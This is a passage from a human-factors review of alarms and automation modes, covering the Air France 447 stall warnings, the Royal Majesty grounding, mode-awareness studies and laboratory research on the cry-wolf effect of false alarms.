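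The flight director may have encouraged the pilot flying to keep the nose up. Its bars show the pilot how to move the aircraft to reach a chosen target. The bars vanished when the airspeeds disagreed and reappeared automatically whenever two of the airspeeds matched again. Before the emergency, the target had been the cruising altitude. When the bars reappeared at 2:10:26, the target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. From 2:10:47 it was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and the bars stayed visible through almost all of the sustained warning. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but neither pilot called for it.

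The recorder did not store the position of the bars, so investigators had to recalculate it. In the seconds after the sustained warning began, the nose stayed close to the horizontal bar and on average slightly above it. This is consistent with a pilot following the bar, and the BEA thinks he probably was, but elsewhere it says it cannot be sure. Even if he was not following the bars closely, they could have made the warning less credible, because they called for the opposite of what recovery required.

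There is more direct evidence that he feared overspeed, but most of it comes late. About 51 seconds into the sustained warning he said "I have the impression we have speed". He then pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Several cues could have misled him:

- A message on the central display gave a maximum speed but no minimum.
- The arrow that predicts changes in speed briefly indicated acceleration around the time the warning began, probably because a probe had just cleared.
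- Pilots learned that buffet could mean either a stall or overspeed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

He first responded to the sustained warning by selecting full power, which does not fit well with a fear of overspeed. He may have changed his mind during that minute or never settled on a diagnosis. The BEA describes his actions as a mixture of responses to a stall and to overspeed. Those actions do not show that he heard a true alarm and rejected it, so Flight 447 is a weaker example of wrongful dismissal than it first appears.

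### What other crews did

To find out whether this crew was unusual, the BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s and A340s lost airspeed data in cruise. The cases came from five airlines, and the BEA chose those for which it had both recorded data and crew reports. The autopilot disconnected in all of them. In 12, the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight, and in the other the change was temporary. The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed was three minutes and 20 seconds. None of the crews appears to have applied the unreliable airspeed procedure, yet every aircraft stayed within its safe limits.

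The stall warning sounded in nine of the 13 cases. Turbulence at cruising speed in alternate law can explain all of these warnings, and only one followed a distinct movement of the controls. In five cases the crew deliberately descended after a warning, once by 3,500 feet. Some crews may therefore have acted on the alarm, though less urgently than the procedure required.

The BEA separately compared crews' accounts of 17 similar events, two of which were also among the 13. These crews had noticed the stall warning and found it surprising, and many thought it inconsistent with the situation. In its analysis, the BEA makes the stronger claim that almost all the crews that heard the warning thought it surprising and irrelevant, but it gives no count for either claim. The accounts also cannot show how often crews fail to hear a warning, because a crew that did not hear one would not report it.

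The crew of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM reacted very differently in November 2003, when ice blocked at least two Pitot probes at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, much as the pilot on Flight 447 did, and one pulled as far as the stick would go. This set off the stall warning several times, but unlike the Flight 447 pilot, they responded by pushing the nose down hard. The angle of attack reached 10 degrees, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA did not count this flight among the 13 because it had no crew report, so nobody knows what the pilots thought of the warning.

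### Whether experience taught crews to doubt the alarm

The BEA concludes from these events that, in alternate law, moderate turbulence in cruise can easily push the angle of attack over the stall warning threshold for a moment. As long as airspeed, pitch and thrust stay normal, the flight is not in danger and does not need the immediate, decisive response that a stall warning is meant to produce. The BEA calls such warnings spurious and says they are likely to damage the alarm's credibility. Strictly, they are nuisance alarms, because the angle does exceed the threshold. The crews who thought the warning did not require an urgent manoeuvre were mostly right.

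Most of the stall warnings in the BEA's sample were harmless, but on Flight 447 the same alarm, in the same fallback mode, did require a response from the crew. The loss of protection made a real stall possible, but it also exposed crews to brief warnings that normal law would have prevented.

That record would not justify ignoring the alarm, since a needless recovery usually does far less harm than a crash. But a recovery still carries risk. On the TAM flight, the load factor fell to −0.26, low enough to lift anyone without a seat belt towards the ceiling.

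It is less clear that experience made crews doubt the warning. A cry-wolf effect requires repeated false alarms, and the BEA says that crews almost never encounter the stall warning in flight or in training. Many of those who doubted it were probably hearing it for the first time outside a simulator. The pilots of Flight 447 had heard two brief warnings that night, and their records show no earlier ones in service. If they doubted the warning, their doubt must have come largely from something other than experience with it.

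Training is one likely source. After their basic flying lessons, both copilots had encountered the stall warning only in one or two simulator sessions for the smaller A320, whose warning threshold often does not depend on Mach number. They practised at low altitude, knew that the warning was coming, and would have seen the speed fall well below normal before it sounded. Those exercises would not have prepared them for a warning at cruising speed, when the angle of attack was only 1.5 degrees below the threshold. An Airbus bulletin of June 2004 on unreliable airspeed also listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms. Remembering that line after losing the airspeeds would have given a pilot reason to disbelieve the alarm, although there is no sign that either copilot was thinking of it.

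Turbulence typically sets off the stall warning only briefly, so the warning's duration was one clue that this time was different. But a pilot can only learn how long a warning will last by waiting. Nine seconds after the sustained warning began, the aircraft had climbed above the height its engines could sustain, and a few seconds later it was too high for its wings to support it at that speed.

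## How operators lose track of the active mode

Operators can judge how much to trust an alarm in a fallback mode only if they know that the mode has changed. One of the pilots of Flight 447 may have thought that normal law was still active when the first stall warnings sounded. Researchers have found gaps in mode awareness among experienced pilots in simulators, and a cruise ship's officers once failed to notice a fallback for more than a day.

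Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, start from the older idea of mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The first research on such errors dealt with word processors and other devices that changed modes only when the user told them to. An automated cockpit also changes modes without a command, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or comes close to an unsafe speed. A pilot who misses such a change can make an error by doing nothing. Mode awareness therefore includes anticipating what the automation will do next. An operator who loses this awareness may experience an automation surprise, in which the system does something the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

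Sarter and Woods give the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore as an example. By their account, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. Because the aircraft was that close, the selection also activated a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which set the engines to idle and maintained speed by descending. The pilot probably didn't expect the mode to change, so he had little reason to check it. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

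Sarter and Woods blame mode errors on weak displays and on gaps in pilots' understanding of the automation. In one type of aircraft, pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. The two causes reinforce each other, because a pilot who cannot see what the automation is doing is unlikely to discover a misunderstanding.

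### What pilots knew and what they looked at

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots, who each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, and an observer recorded what the pilots did and introduced failures. The researchers built the flight around situations they had found to cause trouble in their earlier survey and training observations. They also questioned the pilots during quiet stretches.

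Before take-off, researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle keeps driving the engines towards take-off power, so the levers will move forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it prevented. Some pilots could explain the throttle's behaviour in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

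The closest test of a fallback came during the final descent. At about 3,000 feet, the observer cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The simulated aircraft kept descending at its current rate, and the only sign of the failure on the main attitude display was that the glideslope pointer and guidance bars disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display, and only about half knew what effect the loss would have. People find it harder to notice when something disappears from a screen than when something new appears. The speed display on Flight 447 also lost a marking when the protections failed.

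These results show that gaps in pilots' knowledge can persist after a thousand hours of experience. Some pilots had been unaware of their gaps, and one told the researchers, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without activating the mode needed to reach it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the scenario's tasks. The results do not show how often pilots lose track of a mode on ordinary flights, because the sample was small, the pilots were volunteers, and the researchers had chosen situations likely to expose weaknesses. The researchers also did not measure exactly how long the pilots took to notice the lost glideslope.

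In a later experiment, twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator that tracked their eye movements. They watched basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than the automation's mode indications. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves and missed changes the automation made. At other times they looked at a mode indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Citing this research, *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness of it, and that a pilot can be aware of something without looking directly at it. Eye movements alone therefore cannot measure mode awareness.

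### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), its GPS antenna cable came loose from its connector about 52 minutes later. The receiver fell back to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. Apart from a brief recovery at about 1:09 p.m., the receiver stayed in that mode for the rest of the voyage. Its estimate did not correct for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west.

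The receiver signaled the change with one second of chirps like those of a wristwatch alarm. It then showed "SOL", for no satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning, in small letters on its screen. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It could also trigger a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but did not see them on this voyage. They took the ship's position from the same receiver every hour and plotted it on a chart.

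The receiver also marked its data as invalid. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark, because they expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank data or none. The autopilot therefore accepted the estimates as satellite positions, and the radar map on the central console showed the ship on its planned track.

The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. While satellites were available, this alarm could detect bad GPS data. Once the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The alarm's hit rate for this fault was therefore zero, and the officers could not treat its silence as evidence that the position was correct.

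The officers had good reason to trust that silence. They knew that the GPS sometimes became unreliable, which they called "chopping". When it did, the radar map jumped about and the loud alarm usually sounded, in addition to the chirps and letters from the receiver. The officers had learned to recognise GPS trouble by the most obvious signs, the jumping map and the loud alarm, but neither occurred on this voyage. The NTSB thinks they had come to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver. Human-factors researchers call it a primary/backup inversion when people treat a backup warning as their main source of information.

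The depth alarm was useless for a different reason. At sea, the crew normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to zero to stop it sounding continuously, and investigators found it still at zero after the accident. At the usual setting, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

By then, the ship had drifted about 17 nautical miles off course in some 33 hours, an average of half a knot. The officers could have found the error with Loran-C, a separate, land-based radio navigation system. The navigator expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, and at the average rate the drift would have exceeded that in about two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile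 with the GPS error of at least 15 miles that the master discovered that night. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.

Most of the visible evidence that the ship was in the wrong place came in the last four hours. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west, but he could not identify it by eye because of the glare of the setting sun. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. Lookouts soon reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket Island and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing further.

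The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master he had. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy." A few minutes after 10:10 p.m., a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. At 10:25 p.m. the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

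The second officer's explanation shows how trust in the display could outweigh contrary evidence. He used the GPS to explain why the buoy was missing, though its absence should have made him doubt the GPS. The NTSB does not report how he interpreted the lights or the water, so there is weaker evidence that he explained those away too. A printer at the back of the bridge had been recording GPS courses alternating between 197° and 000° while the ship was heading 336°.

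### States that look alike

The display on the Royal Majesty's central console looked the same whether the position came from satellites or from dead reckoning. Designers can search for such flaws before a system enters service by using formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model of a system has, or lacks, a particular property. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu) reviews work that applies this technique to people's use of automation. One method models the machine, the operator's tasks, the display and what the operator has learned from the manual, then checks whether the display and the operator's knowledge are always enough to choose the right action.

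For a state s, let o(s) be what the operator can observe and r(s) the action that the state calls for. In the simplest version, the design fails if the machine can reach two states, s and t, for which

o(s) = o(t) but r(s) ≠ r(t)

An operator can also remember earlier signals, so a fuller version compares everything the operator could have observed up to that point.

In an invented example, a chemical tank has a high-level alarm. In normal mode, a sensor measures the level, and the alarm means the tank is nearly full. If the sensor fails, the system estimates the level from how long the pump has run. The estimate soon drifts so far that the alarm has no connection with the real level. The operator can read a gauge on the side of the tank, but this takes time. Closing the inlet valve prevents a spill but stops production.

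| State | Mode | Alarm | Right action | Operator's belief if only the alarm is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Silent | Keep filling | Not full |
| 2 | Normal | Sounding | Close the valve | Nearly full |
| 3 | Fallback | Silent | Read the gauge | Not full |
| 4 | Fallback | Sounding | Read the gauge | Nearly full |

The alarm is valid in state 2 and invalid in state 4, but the operator cannot tell those states apart. The operator also cannot tell state 1 from state 3, and those two states call for different actions.

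The check follows the machine and the operator's belief together through every possible sequence of events. They start in agreement, with the machine in state 1 and the operator believing the tank is not full. When the sensor fails, the machine moves to state 3, but nothing visible happens, so the operator's belief does not change. If the estimate then drifts upwards past the alarm level, the machine moves to state 4 and the operator closes the valve unnecessarily. If the estimate drifts downwards, the alarm stays silent and the operator keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

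A light that shows when the system is in fallback mode would solve both problems. The display need not distinguish state 3 from state 4, since the operator should read the gauge in both. The designer could switch the alarm off in fallback mode without losing any information, as long as the light stayed on. A display can safely merge states only if the operator should do the same thing in each.

The same test applies when the mode changes only how likely an alarm is to be true. In the earlier numerical example, the operator should ignore the alarm in normal mode and act on it in the fallback mode, so the alarm would fail the test if nothing showed which mode was active.

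Passing the test does not guarantee that operators will know the mode, because the method checks only whether they have enough information, not whether they notice, understand and remember it. If the tank's system announced the fallback only with a short tone, an operator who heard and remembered it would have enough information, but one who came on duty an hour later would not. The Royal Majesty's receiver distinguished its two modes on its screen for as long as each lasted, so an analysis that included that screen could have passed the bridge as a whole, while an analysis of the central console alone would have failed it.

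### How common surprises are

In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate how often automation surprises operators in routine work, which accidents and purpose-built simulator flights cannot show. The pilots reported an average of about three surprises each per year. The consequences were rarely serious, and fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state.

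Most of the surprises that pilots notice and remember, then, are harmless. A pilot who never discovers a mode change cannot report it in a survey. The Royal Majesty's officers would have reported no surprise at any time in the first 33 hours of the voyage, although the ship was in the wrong mode for nearly all of that time. The survey is therefore better evidence of how often pilots notice automation contradicting their expectations than of how often those expectations are wrong.

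Researchers also disagree about what an automation surprise is. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) used a field survey of pilots to compare two explanations. The first judges an individual pilot's thinking against what the pilot should have known or noticed. The second focuses on sensemaking, the continuing effort to fit events into a coherent account, and treats it as spread across people and equipment. Their data fitted the sensemaking model well.

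The Royal Majesty fits it too. The officers kept plotting positions and looking for buoys, but the plots, the map and the autopilot all depended on one receiver, so they seemed to confirm one another. Telling the officers to watch the map more carefully would not have helped. Still, they could have read the letters on the receiver, and the NTSB faulted both their monitoring and the equipment's design. One survey and one accident are not enough to settle how much weight each explanation deserves.

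Nuclear plants have a similar problem, because operators see most of the plant through instruments. *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010) provides guidance for the specialists who review control-room designs. It treats detecting a degraded system as a matter for design review, so operators are not solely responsible for it. Digital control systems are usually very reliable, so operators get little practice in recognising a degraded one.

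The NRC added the resulting guidance to its standard review guidelines in July 2020. The research behind it drew on existing standards, experiments, plant experience and records of digital failures. Plant records share some of the weakness of a pilot survey, since they can include only failures that somebody eventually detected.

### What counts as an automation failure

Whether any automation failed on the Royal Majesty depends on what "automation failure" means. After a cable came loose, the receiver switched to dead reckoning as its makers intended, and the autopilot followed the positions it received. The accident hardly qualifies if the term covers only malfunctions of automated components. A broader definition, which counts any case where automation leaves people worse off than they expected, would include the accident but also almost any confusing display.

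How researchers define automation failure affects what their experiments can show. Many theories predict how people will perform when automation fails, and a researcher has to choose a failure to test them with. An aid that stops working poses a different problem from one that keeps giving plausible but wrong answers. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that overly narrow and overly broad definitions both limit what such theories can explain. They discuss three aviation events that do not fit the narrow view and propose an initial classification of automation failures and related difficulties for operators.

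Their article drew fifteen commentaries. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) say that the original classification sorts failures by the visible symptoms of design problems. They propose a complementary classification with four main classes, based on how people and automation interact. It builds on an established distinction between practised skills, learned rules and reasoning from knowledge. For a missed fallback, this would mean asking whether the operator was carrying out a routine, applying a rule that no longer held or reasoning from a wrong picture of the system.

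Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to study failures across whole systems of people and machines. On the Royal Majesty, that would include the two manufacturers, which had different ideas about how to mark bad data, and the installer who left the external alarm unconnected. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, considers the limits of the concept of automation failure as the boundaries of the system expand, and sees benefits in keeping several definitions for different purposes.

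Another commentary takes the operator's side. People who run complex systems expect failures, and their first job is to keep the operation under control, whether the fault is in the software or the equipment it commands. They can often diagnose the fault later, but in the meantime they need to know which information to trust. On the Royal Majesty, the loose cable had corrupted the position, the map and the alarm that should have exposed the error.

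## How experience of false alarms changes the response to the next one

An operator who knows which mode is active still has to judge how likely its alarms are to be true, and bases much of that judgement on earlier alarms. People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond to the next one more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Experimenters have produced the effect many times in the laboratory, but they have also found conditions in which it nearly vanishes, and a field study of air traffic controllers found no sign of it.

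Getty and colleagues (1995) measured how fast people responded to alarms. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39% of alarms were true, but people slowed down markedly when only 25% were. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, which Bliss and two colleagues published as a 1995 paper, looked at whether people responded at all. In the experiment, 138 students worked on another task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true, and the rest answered either all of them or none. Researchers have argued about these two response patterns since the 1995 paper. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task had modest effects on the response rate.

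### Matching the odds, or answering all or none

Answering alarms in proportion to their reliability is called probability matching. It produces fewer correct decisions than the cruder all-or-none strategy.

Suppose a share q of the alarms is true and the operator cannot tell which. If the operator answers a share r of them, the expected share of correct decisions is

r·q + (1 − r)·(1 − q)

The first term is the true alarms answered and the second is the false alarms ignored. An operator who matches sets r equal to q, which gives q² + (1 − q)². For every 100 alarms, the strategies give these numbers of correct decisions:

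| True alarms per 100 | Answer all | Answer none | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 82 |
| 25 | 25 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 75 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 82 |

The formula is linear in r, so no mixture of responding and ignoring can beat the better of always responding and never responding. Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms falls furthest short of that better option when 25% or 75% of alarms are true, the lowest and highest rates in Bliss's experiment. In both cases, matching yields 12.5 fewer correct decisions per 100 alarms.

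The number of correct decisions is a poor measure of safety because it treats a missed hazard and a needless response as equally bad. Suppose instead that a miss does four times as much harm as a needless response, and that a quarter of the alarms are true. If one needless response does one unit of harm, ignoring 100 alarms does 100 units, matching (answering a quarter of them at random) does about 94, and answering them all does 75. Answering every alarm is now better than ignoring every alarm, but matching still falls between the two. An operator who matches at this level leaves a random three quarters of the true alarms unanswered.

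### When nobody can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of reliability in four experiments with 256 people, who played operators in a chemical plant. The participants ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, while containers of finished product passed a checkpoint at about six a minute. A red light was an alarm for a faulty product, and a green light meant the product was good. Participants had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they missed a faulty product or reworked a good one.

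Every group had the same detector, which caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed, from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision. The researchers then showed them a table of how often the detector was right and wrong.

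In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of trials, they answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 0.1, and nearly all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. Average response rates at the lower PPVs resembled probability matching, but most individuals did not respond this way. Of the 35 people with a PPV of 0.5 or below, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms and three answered almost all of them. The other 16 answered only some, mostly at a higher rate than matching would predict. Those with a PPV of 0.5, for instance, answered 66%.

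Under these rules, ignoring unreliable alarms made sense. At a PPV of 0.1, a run of 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, of which about four were true. Someone who ignored them all made about 38 correct decisions and had more time for the orders. The groups with PPVs of 0.5 or below did complete more orders than the other two. At 0.5, ignoring the alarms earned no more points than answering them, so the only gain was the time saved.

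The people who answered some alarms and ignored others are harder to explain. Manzey and colleagues think these people compromised because they were reluctant to dismiss alarms altogether. Schuler (2024), in the University of Michigan dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, points out that averaging over the whole period can hide a change in strategy. A person who obeys every alarm at first and later ignores every one has used two extreme strategies in turn, but counts as mixed. Some of the people who appeared to mix their responses may therefore have changed their minds partway through.

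### When checking is possible

The other three experiments let participants check whether an alarm was valid. They could open a menu and select the container to see an image that always showed whether the product was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders. The third experiment nearly doubled that time by requiring a second measurement. The fourth kept the shorter check but gave participants the additional task of replacing the coolant in parts of the plant.

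| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Most common response at PPV 0.1 | Most common response at PPV 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check | Ignore | Obey |
| 2 | 80 | Check takes 8 seconds | Check | Check |
| 3 | 60 | Check takes 14 seconds | Check | Check |
| 4 | 60 | Check takes 8 seconds, extra task | Ignore | Obey |

Letting participants check whether an alarm was true almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, no participant ignored more than 90% of alarms, even in the group for which 90% of alarms were false. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to check mainly when an alarm was as likely to be true as false, and to skip the check when the answer was nearly certain. People did so only at the top of the PPV range. At a PPV of 0.9, they usually obeyed without checking and accepted a 10% risk of needless rework, but at a PPV of 0.1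 they would not accept a 10% risk of a miss, although both mistakes carried the same two-point penalty.

Oddly, participants with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions. They were right on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, compared with 82% at 0.7, because they checked nearly everything. They did less of the other task because of this. Participants in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed an average of about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

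Making the check slower reduced checking only a little, but adding work reduced it more. In the fourth experiment, the 12 people with a PPV of 0.1 ignored most alarms as a group, and three of them ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.3, checking was still the most common response. Bliss and Dunn (2000) also found that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect. A fallback mode often adds work, so it may bring back the effect just when a true alarm is more likely.

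Bliss's 2003 review of alarms with positive predictive values between 0.5 and 0.75 supports the main finding. At most 12% of participants used an all-or-none strategy when they could check the alarms, but the figure reached 52% in some studies where they could not.

The laboratory task made both responding and checking unusually simple. Responding took a couple of clicks, which may have encouraged people to obey reliable alarms, and a check always gave the right answer. The pilots of Flight 447, by contrast, had no angle-of-attack display, so they could judge the stall warning only from other instruments. The participants also saw dozens of alarms in each block and knew how many false ones to expect. The results are better evidence about an alarm that operators encounter every day than about one that may occur once in a career.

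### Whether false alarms also spoil the silence

Meyer expected false alarms to reduce mainly compliance (acting on an alarm) and misses to reduce mainly reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm). If a system raises many false alarms but never misses a hazard, operators have reason to doubt its alarms but can fully trust its silence.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal publication 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people behave this way. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range in half the trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms and no misses in 80 trials, and the fourth had one that gave 32 misses and no false alarms.

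Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. People whose alarm missed failures steered less accurately than people with a perfect alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. But when the alarm did sound, they responded in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as the group with the perfect alarm.

False alarms did more harm than the theory predicts, and enough of them made an alarm worse than no alarm. People who had experienced false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true one, compared with 0.9 seconds for people who had no alarm and had to notice the failure themselves. According to Dixon and colleagues, they also detected failures less accurately than the group with no alarm, and steered worse while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure.

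The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Frequent alarms may have disrupted steering. People may have looked at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alarm. Or, because false alarms are easy to notice and annoying, people may have come to see the whole system as unreliable without separating its two kinds of error.

The alarms in that experiment made only one kind of error, but real alarms usually make both false alarms and misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested systems that made both in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, as a stand-in for screening luggage. A red or green light first showed them the system's judgement. In two groups, the green light was correct 90% of the time, but the red light was correct 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Both groups should have given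 the green light equal weight. The group with the more reliable red light used the green one, while the group with the less reliable red light showed no sign of using it. In the other two groups, only the reliability of the green light differed, and this had no measurable effect on how people responded to the red light.

This result also weakens the idea that people simply notice false alarms more easily than misses, because both kinds of advice appeared as a light and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues think people may fear misses more than false alarms, so that any loss of confidence in a system makes them less willing to rely on it when it doesn't raise an alarm. Participants in Manzey's experiments preferred to check improbable alarms, which fits this explanation.

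However, those experiments do not show the crossover itself. When 90% of alarms were false but 98% of green lights were correct, participants who could check the green lights did not. When only 93% of green lights were correct, they checked about 40% of them, although fewer alarms were false. They were responding to misses, as Meyer predicted. Unlike Dixon's participants, they had seen a table listing each kind of error. Each check also took them eight seconds of work, whereas Dixon's participants could glance at the gauge whenever they liked. Doubt about a silent alarm may affect behavior mainly when checking takes little effort.

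A change of threshold usually alters both kinds of error. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while an imperfect alarm monitored other aircraft. Between two experiments, the researchers lowered the alarm's threshold, which raised the ratio of false alarms to misses from 1:1 to 4:1. Compliance fell, but steering improved. Their counts for the simple two-state alarm show that the PPV fell only from 78% to 72%, while the NPV rose from 71% to 82%. The pilots could therefore rely more on the alarm's silence, and its alerts were still almost as credible as before. By contrast, only 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm group of Dixon's experiment were true.

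False alarms reduce compliance and sometimes reliance, while misses reduce reliance. The evidence that misses also affect compliance is much weaker. Schuler's dissertation, which pools results from 22 studies, found that obeying alarms without checking rose with positive predictive value (PPV) at about the same rate as trusting silence rose with negative predictive value (NPV). That comparison does not test whether false alarms affect reliance or misses affect compliance, because it relates compliance only to PPV and reliance only to NPV.

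When a fallback mode makes an alarm give more false alarms, operators may also start to trust it less when it is silent. This doubt would waste attention if the alarm still caught every hazard, but it would be useful if the fault had also made the alarm miss some.

### Trust or calculation

The usual assumption about the cry-wolf effect is that false alarms reduce trust, and that reduced trust makes people ignore alarms. Alternatively, people may estimate how often alarms are true and choose the response with the best expected outcome. They may then ignore an alarm without feeling any particular distrust.

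In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared these explanations using the chemical plant task, with no way for participants to check the alarms. Participants estimated how many alarms were true and marked their trust in the alarms on a 20-centimetre line. The number of participants, their average age and the split between men and women are the same as in Manzey's first experiment, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same people.

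Participants estimated the alarms' reliability fairly accurately, though they overestimated the worst alarms and underestimated the best. Their estimates predicted how often they responded, with a correlation of 0.65. Trust, however, was lowest when half the alarms were true and higher at both ends of the range, so people reported more trust in an alarm that was wrong nine times in ten than in one that was wrong half the time. Once the researchers accounted for perceived reliability, trust did not explain the response. Bustamante (2009), using a different statistical method, had also found little evidence that trust links an alarm's properties to people's behaviour.

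Part of the disagreement may come from what the trust question measured. Wiczorek and Manzey think participants were rating predictability, and an alarm that is nearly always wrong is predictable. Lee and See define trust as the expectation of help in reaching a goal, which should be low for an alarm that is wrong 90% of the time. Participants also could not compare the alarms with the underlying data, which is one way people come to understand and trust a system. Two studies that Wiczorek and Manzey cite, by Madhavan and colleagues (2006) and Lees and Lee (2007), did find a close link between trust and response.

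The participants were not consistently rational either. Some people whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3 used a mixed strategy that could only lower their expected score on the alarm task, and participants in the later experiments checked alarms that were almost certainly false. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that when people know the odds and the penalties, their estimate of the odds predicts their behaviour better than a trust rating does. Pilots and ships' officers seldom know either the odds or the penalties precisely, so a vague attitude such as trust may matter more for them, but there is no evidence for this in these experiments.

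The fix depends on why operators ignore an alarm. If they dislike or distrust it, reassurance and explanation might help. If they ignore it because it is usually false and they have other work to do, they will need better alarms, easier ways to check them or less work.

### Controllers and hospital staff

Air traffic controllers seem especially likely to show the cry-wolf effect, because many of their conflict alerts need no action. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low.

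*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts at air traffic control centres to see how controllers had responded. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not act on, but the study found no evidence that these unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), gives slightly different totals for five facilities and reports that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close.

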